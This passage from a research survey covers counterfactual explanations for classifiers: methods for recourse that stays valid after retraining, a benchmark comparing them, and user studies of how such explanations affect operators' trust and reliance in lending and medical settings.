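where w stands for the classifier's weights, δ for a change to them and Δ for the set of changes that the method allows for. The penalty ℓ is high when the changed classifier refuses x″, and c is the cost of moving from x to x″. The search alternates between two steps. It finds the allowed change that does most damage to the current candidate, then moves the candidate slightly to do better under that change. Adversarial training uses a similar loop, but disturbs the inputs instead of the weights.

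For the invented lender, suppose Δ includes changes of up to 0.01 in each weight and 0.1 in the constant. The worst case for the applicant who repaid 5 is an income weight of 0.09, a debt weight of −0.21 and a constant of −2.1, which gives a score of −0.45. For the counterfactual to hold under every allowed change, the applicant has to repay 7.14 instead of 5.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three pairs of real datasets. The first pair was the German credit data before and after other researchers corrected coding errors. The second was earlier and later small-business loans in California, and the third was data on pupils at two Portuguese schools. They trained one model on each dataset in a pair, generated counterfactuals for the first model and checked them on the second. The table gives the results for logistic regression. Each cell shows the average sum of absolute changes, followed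 by the share of counterfactuals that were valid for the second model. AR is an exact search for linear classifiers.

| Method | Corrected credit data | Later loans | Other school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (Wachter) | 1.02; 54% | 3.57; 31% | 8.37; 29% |
| AR | 0.85; 53% | 1.50; 16% | 5.29; 43% |
| ROAR | 3.13; 94% | 3.14; 98% | 10.88; 67% |

On the loan data, only about one in six of AR's counterfactuals survived. Nearly all of ROAR's did, but they required about twice as much change, and almost four times as much on the credit data. A third of ROAR's counterfactuals still failed when the second model came from another school, presumably because the two models differed by more than ROAR had allowed for.

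For neural networks, ROAR uses LIME to fit a linear approximation around the case and then protects against changes to that approximation. On the credit data, only 78% of the counterfactuals ROAR generated for the neural network were valid for the original model, so more than a fifth of the applicants would have received wrong advice even before retraining.

Some of the large input changes ROAR requires may be unnecessary, because its search can miss the best counterfactual. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025) checked this in *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* with an algorithm that finds the optimum for linear models. They limit the sum of the absolute changes to the weights. The most damaging change within that limit alters only one weight, the one attached to the feature with the largest absolute value, by the full amount allowed. With d features there are only 2d such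 changes, so the algorithm finds the best counterfactual for each and returns the best of those.

They claim the proof also covers other ways of limiting the change, but the argument seems to work only for this one. Suppose two features have values of 3 and 4 and, under a different limit, the Euclidean length of the weight change can be at most 1. Changing one weight lowers the score by at most 4, while reducing the two weights by 0.6 and 0.8 lowers it by 5.

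Kyaw and colleagues compare methods by their "price", which is the penalty for missing the target plus λ times the cost, both under the worst change. With the sum of changes limited, ROAR's price was 21% to 100% above the optimum on the German credit data and 63% to 2,500% above it on the business loans. The 2,500% figure compares an average of 1.04 with one of 0.04, and a few very bad results probably account for it, since ROAR's results varied widely in that setting. Still, ROAR's poor search accounts for part of the price that had seemed due to robustness.

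### Other ways to represent the future model

*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) compares ROAR with five other methods, each based on a different idea of how the model might change.

RBR, which Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Robust Bayesian Recourse*, allows for changes in the data. It draws random cases near the decision boundary, labels them with the current classifier and fits a smooth distribution to each class. It then lets both distributions shift by a limited amount. For each candidate counterfactual, it finds the shift that gives the highest ratio of refusal likelihood to approval likelihood, and it searches for the candidate whose highest ratio is lowest.

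RobX uses only the current model. It draws random points around a candidate and computes

stability = mean probability of the target class − its standard deviation

If the probability is 0.8 at every point, the stability is 0.8. If it is 0.6 at half the points and 1.0 at the others, the mean is still 0.8, but the stability is 0.6. When a candidate's stability is below a threshold, RobX moves the candidate towards an approved training case that meets the threshold. The idea is that retraining is unlikely to reverse a decision in a region where the classifier is confident throughout. This works only if the classifier's probabilities are meaningful, because an overconfident classifier would make fragile candidates look stable.

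RNCE certifies counterfactuals for neural networks by replacing each weight with an interval, such as the current value plus or minus 0.005, and calculating the lowest output that any combination of weights in those intervals could produce. If that output is still an approval, the counterfactual remains valid for every weight change within the intervals. With the intervals from the ROAR example, the applicant who repaid 5 has a lowest possible score of −0.45 and fails the test, while one who repaid 7.5 has a lowest possible score of 0.075 and passes.

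APΔS also assumes limited changes to the weights, but samples them at random. With Kostrzewa and Zięba's settings, it draws 1,378 changed models. If fewer than 99.5% of the possible changes kept the counterfactual valid, the chance of it staying valid in all 1,378 models would be below 0.995¹³⁷⁸, or about 0.1%. So if it does stay valid in all of them, APΔS gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of such changes would keep it valid. This guarantee is weaker than RNCE's because it allows a few harmful changes.

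BetaRCE doesn't limit the weights at all. Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change*, ask the user to describe which kinds of retraining are likely, such as new random starting weights or a different sample of the data. The program then works as follows:

1. Retrain the model 32 times in the ways described.
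2. Generate a counterfactual with any ordinary method.
3. Count how many of the 32 models approve it, and use the count to estimate how likely a future model is to approve it too.
4. If the lower bound of that estimate is below the level the user asked for, search outwards from the counterfactual for one that passes.

If all 32 retrained models approve a counterfactual, the 95% confidence lower bound on the probability that a retrained model will approve it is about 0.94. If only 31 approve, the bound falls to about 0.88, so a user who requires at least 0.9 needs all 32 to approve. The lender trains the 32 models only once, because the same models can check every applicant's counterfactual.

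In Stępka and colleagues' experiments, BetaRCE mostly met its target. The exception was HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, where 88% of counterfactuals survived retraining on new samples, against a target of 90%. The guarantee covers only the kinds of retraining that the user described. When the model was retrained in a different way, the share that survived fell by up to 4 percentage points.

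### One test for all the methods

Each method's designers chose which model changes to test it against, so results from different papers aren't comparable. For example, Stępka and colleagues report that about 41% of ROAR's counterfactuals survived on the Diabetes dataset, while Kostrzewa and Zięba report 93%.

In September 2026, Kostrzewa and Zięba published a test in which every method faces the same changes. They used four datasets with only numerical features and trained five neural networks on each, differing only in their random starting weights. They then made 200 variants of each network, 25 of each of eight kinds. Without access to these variants, each method generated one counterfactual per refused case, and Kostrzewa and Zięba ran all the variants on it. The last column of the table gives the average share of test predictions that differed between a variant and its original network.

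| Kind of change | How the variants were made | Predictions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap retraining | Training cases redrawn at random, with repeats | 4.92 |
| Architecture | Different number or size of layers | 4.69 |
| New initialisation | Different random starting weights | 4.57 |
| Label update | 1%, 5% or 10% of training labels flipped | 3.69 |
| Training settings | Different optimiser, learning rate or weight decay | 3.10 |
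| Data addition | 25% to 100% of a reserved set of cases added | 2.18 |
| Data deletion | 1%, 5% or 10% of training cases removed | 1.87 |
| Bounded parameter change | Every weight moved by at most 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.95 |

The next table gives the results for the counterfactuals, averaged over all eight kinds of change. Each cell shows the percentage of valid counterfactuals that remained valid, then the distance from the factual input, measured as the average change per feature in MADs. The RobX rows use two stability thresholds, which Kostrzewa and Zięba set at the median and the 90th percentile of the approved training cases.

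| Method | Breast Cancer | Diabetes | Wine Quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (Wachter) | 67.8; 1.16 | 58.6; 0.45 | 60.2; 0.31 | 52.1; 0.44 |
| Nearest real case | 94.8; 1.55 | 85.9; 1.20 | 82.0; 0.72 | 83.1; 0.86 |
| APΔS | 58.5; 0.69 | 83.5; 0.28 | 95.7; 0.24 | 94.7; 0.36 |
| RBR | 77.1; 1.10 | 81.7; 0.54 | 76.5; 0.33 | 66.8; 0.49 |
| ROAR | 94.9; 1.23 | 93.2; 1.31 | 93.1; 0.41 | 92.7; 0.48 |
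| BetaRCE | 97.0; 1.86 | 99.3; 1.13 | 97.1; 0.53 | 97.8; 0.92 |
| RNCE | 98.5; 1.57 | 97.9; 1.34 | 98.9; 0.86 | 99.2; 0.95 |
| RobX, median threshold | 99.9; 1.92 | 100.0; 1.36 | 99.9; 0.80 | 100.0; 0.96 |
| RobX, high threshold | 100.0; 2.62 | 100.0; 2.32 | 100.0; 1.30 | 100.0; 1.37 |

These averages hide large differences between kinds of change. On Breast Cancer, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived bounded parameter changes, but only 16% survived a new architecture and 11% a new initialisation. RobX was the most consistent, with at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals surviving every kind of change on every dataset. The survival rate was always at least 95% for RNCE and above 91% for BetaRCE.

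New starting weights invalidated 89% of the counterfactuals but changed fewer than 5% of ordinary predictions. One reason for the difference is that the counterfactuals lie close to the boundary, where ordinary cases are rare. But if the boundary were equally likely to move in either direction, about half of them should have survived. The search probably makes more of them fail, because it looks for the place where this particular network's boundary comes closest to the person. That place may be an accidental bulge, which another network is unlikely to have in the same spot.

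The percentages also leave out counterfactuals that were never valid. On Wine Quality, only 72.8% of ROAR's counterfactuals were valid for the current model, so 67.8% of requests led to a counterfactual that was valid both before and after a typical change. This is a lower share than with the nearest real case.

### What the certificates leave uncovered

The APΔS certificates cover only small changes to the weights of the same network, so these results do not refute them. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the size of those changes by training copies of each network for one more pass on a small reserved set of cases. On the Breast Cancer dataset, no weight moved by more than 0.008. Changes this small are realistic for a light update, but not for training a new network from scratch.

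The amount of extra training may also explain why APΔS did so much better on the two larger datasets. Their reserved sets were about ten times as big, so each network took more training steps and its weights moved by up to 0.05. APΔS therefore guarded against larger weight changes on these datasets, which seems to have helped against other kinds of retraining too.

Allowing for much larger weight changes doesn't work. Kostrzewa and Zięba also trained networks from new starting points, and the weights differed by a maximum of 0.62 to 0.71 on Breast Cancer. When they gave APΔS limits of this size, it found no counterfactual for any of the cases they tried.

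The distance between two models' weights is a poor measure of how differently they behave. If the invented lender multiplied both weights and the constant by 10, every decision would stay the same, although the constant would move from −2 to −20. But a fall of 0.3 in the constant alone invalidates the applicant's counterfactual. Neural networks can represent the same decisions with different weights in many more ways, for instance by swapping two neurons together with their connections. A limit on this distance wide enough to include the retrained network also includes many networks that make absurd decisions, and no counterfactual is valid for all of them.

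RNCE's certificate has the same scope, yet on average between 97.9% and 99.2% of its counterfactuals survived retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to the way they retrained the models, not to the certificate. Retraining the models differently could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals without contradicting the certificate.

The training data for every variant in the test came from the same dataset, with at most a tenth of the labels flipped, so none of the eight kinds of variant represents a recession, a new group of customers or any other real shift in the population. When Upadhyay and colleagues trained on later loans, the nearest counterfactuals mostly failed, and this test does not establish that RobX would have done as well on those loans as it did here. The test also allowed every feature to change, including any that a person could not alter.

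### How much further people have to go

RobX with the high threshold produced the counterfactuals furthest from the original inputs on all four datasets. They were 36% to 71% further away than with the median threshold, which already kept at least 99.9% of counterfactuals valid. An applicant would therefore have needed much more effort under the high threshold for almost no gain in validity.

On some data, BetaRCE offers a compromise that keeps counterfactuals closer to the original inputs. On Wine Quality, its counterfactuals were a third closer than those of RobX with the median threshold, and 97.1% of them survived retraining.

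A counterfactual that is further from the original input is not necessarily more robust to model change. On the Diabetes dataset, the nearest real case was further away than BetaRCE's counterfactual but less likely to survive. Robust counterfactuals also aren't always further away than those from an ordinary method. On Wine Quality and HELOC, APΔS produced closer counterfactuals than gradient descent, and about 95% of them survived, compared with 60% (Wine Quality) and 52% (HELOC) for gradient descent. Gradient descent doesn't reliably find the nearest counterfactual, so a comparison with it can understate how much extra distance robustness requires.

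### Measuring agreement between models in advance

*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) describes CROCE, a method that combines BetaRCE's idea of retraining many models with a model of what realistic cases look like. The lender trains 40 models on different random samples of its data and records the average probability of approval they give each training case. It then trains a normalising flow, a network that turns random noise into realistic cases through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the network can also calculate how likely any given case is. The flow takes the 40 models' average as an extra input, so it learns what cases look like at each level of agreement.

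To find a counterfactual, the program chooses a change δ and a level of agreement s that solve

min over δ, s ≥ γ: ‖δ‖₁ + α · max(0, τ − log p(x + δ | s))

The first term is the sum of absolute changes. The second penalises cases whose log-likelihood, at the chosen level of agreement, is below τ, the log-likelihood of a typical training case. The user sets the minimum level of agreement, γ, and can raise it without retraining the flow.

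Kostrzewa and colleagues interpret γ as the minimum share of models that should agree, but an average probability doesn't measure that share. The average can be 0.7 when all 40 models approve, each with a probability of 0.7, or when only a little over 40% approve with certainty and the rest give approval a probability just below 0.5.

Kostrzewa and colleagues tested CROCE on neural networks trained on entirely different samples from the original model's. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of these networks that assigned the counterfactuals to the intended class, followed by the distance (the sum of absolute changes). They scaled the features differently for this test, so the distances are not comparable with those in the previous table.

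| Method | Diabetes | HELOC |
|---|---|---|
| RobX, low threshold | 77.0; 0.55 | 78.6; 1.39 |
| RobX, high threshold | 92.6; 1.45 | 96.8; 3.35 |
| BetaRCE | 85.5; 0.62 | 79.2; 1.86 |
| CROCE, γ = 0.7 | 90.2; 0.63 | 92.9; 2.20 |
| CROCE, γ = 0.9 | 99.4; 0.99 | 97.7; 3.25 |

On Diabetes, CROCE with γ = 0.9 gave better results than the stricter version of RobX while changing the inputs a third less. The two were close on HELOC. CROCE offers no formal guarantee, and even the validity of its counterfactuals for the current model depends on how well the flow has learned the data, though nearly all were valid in these experiments. Two of CROCE's three designers later ran the unified test but did not include CROCE.

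### A promise from the lender

All these methods leave the lender free to change its model and put the burden on the applicant. A lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) insists that a bank must be able to approve anyone who fully carries out its recommendations. Upadhyay and colleagues insist on this too, but they don't say for how long.

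Suppose 100 people are in the invented applicant's position. If the lender's advice guards against a fall of 0.5 in the constant, each person has to repay 2.5 more than the current formula requires, or 250 in total, whether or not the constant falls. If the lender instead promises to honour its advice, each person repays 5. The lender then loses out only if the constant falls, because it may have to make up to 100 loans that its new model would refuse. It can count these loans before introducing the new model by running that model on every counterfactual it has issued but not yet honoured.

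A lender can make this promise without access to the model's weights, so it also works for one that buys its model from another firm. Ferrario and Loi's own remedy, which is to retrain using the counterfactuals already issued, is harder for such a lender to apply. Jiang and colleagues describe a version that adds these counterfactuals to the training data, which makes the new model more likely to approve them. But the counterfactuals describe imaginary applicants, so nobody has observed whether they repay, and Jiang and colleagues warn that adding them may unbalance the data.

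How far a lender should honour its promise depends on why the model changed. If the lender only retrained from new starting weights and the new model is no more accurate than the old one, it has little reason to prefer the new refusal. If it retrained because similar borrowers had begun to default, the refusal is evidence that the applicant is a greater risk, and the risk of default that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised against unconditional promises applies here too. A lender could make an exception for such cases, but the applicant would have to know about it before starting to repay.

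Stępka and colleagues say that a counterfactual must stay valid for as long as the person needs to act on it, which for the 32-year-old in the German credit example was a year. Advice can fail even without retraining. If a lender has a fixed sum to lend and many applicants improve at once, some may qualify after the money has run out, and a promise that covered only changes to the model would not protect them. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) therefore looks at the reliability of recourse over time, beyond whether a single counterfactual stays valid.

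## How counterfactuals affect operators' trust and decisions

An operator, such as a loan officer or a radiologist, has to decide whether to accept the classifier's output for the case in front of them. A counterfactual is useful to them if it helps them accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Unlike an applicant, they don't have to carry out the change it describes or hope that the change will still work after the classifier is retrained.

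Researchers rarely test how counterfactual explanations affect operators' trust and decisions. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21% of the papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested specific properties of the proposed method.

### Why higher trust can lower accuracy

Stated trust is the level of trust operators report in a questionnaire. Reliance is their behavior, measured by how often they accept the classifier's output. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

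Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 of a classifier's decisions, 80 of which are correct. The table shows what the officer does without explanations and then with explanations that make the classifier seem more trustworthy. The numbers are invented.

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right (80 cases) | Correct decision: 72 → 76 | Under-reliance: 8 → 4 |
| Classifier wrong (20 cases) | Over-reliance: 8 → 16 | Correct decision: 12 → 4 |

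The officer now accepts 92 outputs instead of 80, but makes only 80 correct decisions instead of 84, because 8 of the 12 additional outputs accepted are wrong. Accepting every output without review would also have produced 80 correct decisions.

Stated trust can also differ from reliance. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The study suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to check.

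### Therapists with a classifier that was often wrong

Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, measured how counterfactuals change all four cells of such a table. Seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with no such experience watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. The participants assessed how fully the patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for instance by leaning.

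Participants first assessed each video on their own, then saw a neural network's score with an explanation and gave a final assessment. In one condition, the explanation was a chart of the three features that SHAP ranked highest. The other added written counterfactuals generated with DiCE, such as how far two measures of joint movement would have to fall for the score to drop from "full" to "limited" movement. Every participant assessed eight cases in each condition, chosen so that the network was right in three and wrong in five.

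With counterfactuals, the 17 participants made 29 more correct decisions out of 136. Lee and Chew report this in their summary as a 21% reduction in over-reliance, but it is the net result of two opposite effects. The table shows each effect separately, with totals calculated from the number of cases.

| Effect of adding counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 11 more, out of 35 | 28 more, out of 50 |
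| Right outputs accepted | 6 fewer, out of 21 | 4 fewer, out of 30 |

The counterfactuals seem to have made participants more sceptical in general, which helped because the network was wrong in most of the cases. If therapists reacted the same way to a classifier that was wrong in 15 cases out of 100, they would reject about 5 more of its errors but also about 24 more of its correct outputs. On these figures, counterfactuals would help therapists only if the classifier were wrong almost half the time, and laypeople only if it were wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

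These thresholds are based on only a few decisions, and therapists might become less suspicious of a classifier that rarely erred. The network performed much better on the full dataset than on the chosen cases. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, averaged 0.93 for completing the movement and 0.79 for compensation.

The benefit of counterfactuals seems smaller when participants are compared with their own first assessments. When the network was wrong, its output lowered the therapists' F1 score by 8.6 points out of 100 with the chart alone and by 2.8 with counterfactuals. Laypeople's score fell by 18.0 points with the chart alone and by 14.0 with counterfactuals. These differences between the conditions are hard to reconcile with the much larger ones in the table. The discrepancy may arise because participants' first assessments were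 already better in the counterfactual condition.

Average stated trust fell from 73.78 out of 100 with the chart to 45.20 with counterfactuals. Lee and Chew consider the lower figure more realistic because the network was right in only 37.5% of the cases. Participants also found the system with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, although it led to better decisions.

The content of the counterfactuals may not have caused the improvement. Participants took 75 seconds per decision with counterfactuals and 57 without, and Lee and Chew cite earlier research in which slowing people down reduced over-reliance. The experiment also had no condition in which participants saw the network's output without an explanation.

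### Doctors and counterfactual X-rays

Singla et al. (2021) tested counterfactual X-rays on 12 radiology residents. Each resident examined six chest X-rays, each with a classifier's decision about whether the heart was enlarged. They first saw the decision without an explanation. Then they saw three explanations in random order: a heat map, a video made with CycleGAN (a network that translates images from one class to another), and a video from the researchers' own generator, in which the X-ray gradually changed until the decision reversed.

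The residents rated how well they understood the decision on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.14 without an explanation, 3.31 with the heat map, 3.24 with CycleGAN and 3.72 with the researchers' own counterfactuals. Only the researchers' counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation, and residents chose them as the most helpful in 57% of responses.

These ratings don't show whether the residents could tell right decisions from wrong ones. The residents' comments suggest that people can feel they understand a classifier without any information about it. In 23 of the 72 responses they gave when they had no explanation, the residents either linked understanding to the decision being correct or assumed that the classifier reasoned as they did.

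*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. In this 2023 study, two radiologists assessed 240 predictions and rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that each was correct. Compared with attribution methods, counterfactuals raised their confidence by 0.15 points for correct positive predictions and by 0.04 points for false positives, and the latter change was not significant. Confidence should rise more for correct predictions than for false ones, as it did here, but the difference is tiny and comes from only two people.

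In an earlier study of the same generator, *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), one reader commented that for most diseases the counterfactuals made them more confident that the model used the same features as a radiologist. But the reader also described X-rays in which the model correctly predicted a mass while apparently missing large, plainly visible masses. The right response to such a case is to accept the output but trust the model less, and a count of accepted and rejected outputs would not capture that loss of trust.

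### Understanding a classifier or only feeling that one does

If counterfactuals teach people how a classifier works, people who see them should become better at predicting its decisions on new cases. Warren and colleagues tested this with 127 volunteers and a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had eaten.

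Participants first practised predicting the app's decisions, with feedback. One group saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the alcohol limit with 3 units instead of 5. A second group saw causal explanations ("because he drank 5 units"), and a third saw only a description of the decision. All three groups then predicted the app's decisions about new people without help.

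Counterfactuals led to better predictions than the descriptions, but not better than the causal explanations. Still, participants found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. They also understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more easily than those about quantities, such as weight. This matters for lending, where incomes and debts are quantities.

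In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) found the same mismatch when participants rated each explanation as they saw it. In their first experiment, 177 people studied 16 of an app's decisions about either alcohol or the safety of chemicals, then predicted 16 more. They rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted no better with them. In a second experiment, participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the app's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. Counterfactuals may therefore help people learn more about the subject than about the classifier. That helps an operator only if the classifier is right about the subject, as it was in this experiment.

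Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) report a much larger benefit in *GANterfactual*. They asked 118 people, only eight of whom had any healthcare experience, to predict whether a classifier would diagnose pneumonia in each of 12 X-rays. Participants who used counterfactual images predicted far better than those who used heat maps from LIME or LRP, a method that traces a decision back through a network's layers. The study had no group without explanations.

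The task gave the counterfactual group an unfair advantage. While predicting the classifier's output, these participants had a slider that turned the X-ray into its counterfactual. If the lungs became clearer, the classifier had probably classified the original as pneumonia, because a counterfactual is generated to fall in the other class. This clue, which a heat map doesn't offer, let participants answer correctly without learning anything about the classifier. The descriptions participants gave afterwards are better evidence of what they understood. Those who had used counterfactuals were more likely to recognise that the classifier relied on cloudy areas in the lungs.

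The trust scores suggest that counterfactuals may lead people to trust an unreliable classifier. Mertes and colleagues chose the X-rays so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw counterfactuals still trusted it more than those who saw LRP heat maps, although the difference from LIME was not significant. After each prediction, participants learned what the classifier had decided, but apparently not the true diagnosis, so they had little chance to discover how unreliable it was.

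The most recent of these experiments, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), found no significant benefit from ordinary counterfactuals. In it, 236 people online estimated house prices with a model's help. One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw feature importance scores, single counterfactuals, or counterfactuals that gave a range. For the invented lender, a single counterfactual is "with a debt of 5, you would have been approved", and a range is "with a debt anywhere from 0 to 5".

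Participants first estimated prices with the model's prediction and any explanation in view. The group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations, but the other two groups did not. Participants then predicted the model's output for new houses without help, and no group did this better than another. Finally, they chose for each house whether to use the model or their own judgement. The group with ranges chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

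Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior, which goes beyond their data. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly in the estimation task, and the difference between single counterfactuals and no explanation narrowly missed significance. Both kinds of counterfactual may help a little. The extra reliance on the model was probably beneficial in this experiment, because participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgement. But the analysis doesn't show whether they could tell which houses the model got wrong.

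### What people prefer

Many studies ask people which counterfactuals they like, which is easier to measure than whether counterfactuals improve their decisions. For her doctoral thesis at the University of Tartu, Marharyta Domnich created CounterEval, a dataset in which more than 200 people rated explanations on qualities such as clarity, completeness, fairness and realism. According to ERR Novaator's *Doktoritöö*, an Estonian news report on the thesis, realism and trust mattered most, and satisfaction fell sharply when an explanation seemed unrealistic. People with a medical or technical background often wanted more detail, while other users often cared more about simplicity.

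Users often prefer a counterfactual other than the nearest one. In a pilot study reported in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 crowd workers preferred the counterfactual chosen by proximity in only 63.81% of cases. A two-day study in which 41 people considered realistic credit applications led to a model of how users choose. The model predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy, which supports the idea that the burden of a change should be judged separately for each user.

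People also change more than the minimum when they create counterfactuals themselves. In two user studies reported in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) found that participants made meaningful edits that brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class.

These preferences could lead developers who want good ratings to choose less faithful explanations. Users will probably prefer a generator that replaces strange changes with realistic ones, even when a strange change is what affected the classifier's output and operators should know about it.

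Language models may soon make such ratings much cheaper to collect. Domnich found that models such as GPT-4 could imitate people's ratings with accuracy as high as 85% to 90%. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) instructs language models to act as participants in experiments on reliance. Such simulations could help researchers discard poor explanations early, but the explanations people like don't always help them decide, and a model that imitates their ratings reproduces this problem.

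### When explanations reassure people

An experiment from Dublin shows how strongly an explanation can affect trust, though it studied people subject to a decision rather than operators, and its explanations were not counterfactuals. UCD Smurfit School's 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports that 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. Some learned how the AI worked, some how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

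Explanations raised cognitive trust, which is confidence that the process is reliable, from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of the process and to 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. Participants' feeling that the court respected them accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

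The experiment did not test whether the trust was deserved. An explanation could spare someone a pointless appeal if the decision was right, but it could also discourage them from getting a wrong decision corrected. Feeling respected doesn't help anyone tell whether the decision was right.

One remedy is to give people reasons against the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) did this only when a user's trust was high, and over-reliance in those cases fell by 10% to 23%. The benefit was smaller when users saw the opposing reasons every time, and in one setting their decisions were worse than with no intervention. Counterfactuals might work better for operators if the system also showed them only when trust was high. The therapists might then have rejected fewer correct outputs.

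Support doesn't always involve a choice between more scepticism and more acceptance of AI answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. None was a counterfactual, but the study reported results separately for right and wrong AI answers.

| Support | Agreed with correct AI answers (%) | Recovered from wrong AI answers (%) |
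|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| AI answer with probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 |

Like the therapists' counterfactuals, adding probabilities led participants to recover from more wrong answers but agree with fewer correct ones. Both figures changed by 7.5 points, so adding probabilities would help only if the AI were wrong more than half the time. The language model's explanations improved both figures, but participants still failed to recover from more than half of the wrong answers.

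### Whether people notice bad explanations

Celar and Byrne also tested an app that gave wrong decisions and explanations. In their third and fourth experiments, participants found these explanations less helpful about alcohol than about chemical safety, the reverse of the pattern with correct explanations. They apparently noticed the errors when they knew something about the subject. An operator who is new to a field may not know enough to notice them.

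Knowledge of the subject isn't enough to detect an unfaithful counterfactual. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment with 85 medical students and doctors, provides terms for this problem, although its explanations were text and heat maps rather than counterfactuals. Three radiologists judged whether the AI's advice and its explanation were correct for each X-ray. Wrong advice is "revealing" if its explanation is poor, because the explanation exposes the error, and "misleading" if its explanation is good. Right advice is "confusing" with a poor explanation and "convincing" with a good one.

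A faithful counterfactual for a wrong decision should often reveal the error. In the earlier example of a classifier that relies on a hospital's label, a doctor would see the label change and know at once that something was wrong. If the generator cleared a shadow from the lung instead, the explanation would be misleading, and the doctor's expertise would make the error harder to catch because the change would fit what they know about the disease.

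Operators may also notice a strange change without being able to tell whether the classifier or the generator caused it. In the experiment by Singla et al., 17 of the residents' responses about the researchers' own counterfactuals mentioned changes in density or other details unrelated to an enlarged heart. The researchers suggest that the classifier may have learned shortcuts. But residents made the same complaint equally often about CycleGAN, which frequently failed to reverse the classifier's decision, so the generators may have introduced these changes.

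Experiments with programs that learn tasks such as games by trial and error give mixed results on whether counterfactuals help people detect faults. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants identified which of two programs was flawed far more often with generated counterfactuals than with the nearest real examples, which varied in quality and often confused them. In *ACTER* (2024), participants found counterfactual sequences of actions more useful and detailed than other explanations, but were no better at identifying or correcting failures.

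Neither experiment tested deliberate deception. Slack and colleagues manipulated models to mislead counterfactual search algorithms and pass a fairness audit, but this doesn't show whether a human auditor would have become suspicious. Lee and Chew's therapists saw counterfactuals that nobody had tampered with, so their scepticism doesn't show that they would have recognised a manipulated one.

A direct test would mix ordinary counterfactuals with ones that also change a feature the classifier ignores. Both kinds would reverse the decision, so operators could not tell them apart by running the classifier on the complete counterfactual. They would have to undo the changes one at a time, and the experiment could measure how many operators think to do this when given the tools.

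### From experiments to daily work

For working professionals, relying too little on AI can be as much of a problem as relying too much. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a 2025 experiment in which 223 dermatologists diagnosed a case, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They switched in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were first wrong and the AI was right, and they kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases where they were first right and the AI was wrong.

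The dermatologists therefore corrected 139 errors and introduced 82, a net gain of 57 correct diagnoses. Following the AI in all these disagreements would have corrected 1,384 errors and introduced 569, a net gain of 815. An explanation that made these dermatologists more sceptical of the AI would have been the wrong remedy. The advice didn't include counterfactuals, so we can't tell from this experiment whether counterfactuals would have persuaded the dermatologists to switch in the right cases.

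Other clinicians make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study, found that physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found ten that describe over-reliance or related biases. It also reports that some clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an error. The effect of a counterfactual probably depends on whether an operator already tends to accept or dismiss a system's advice.

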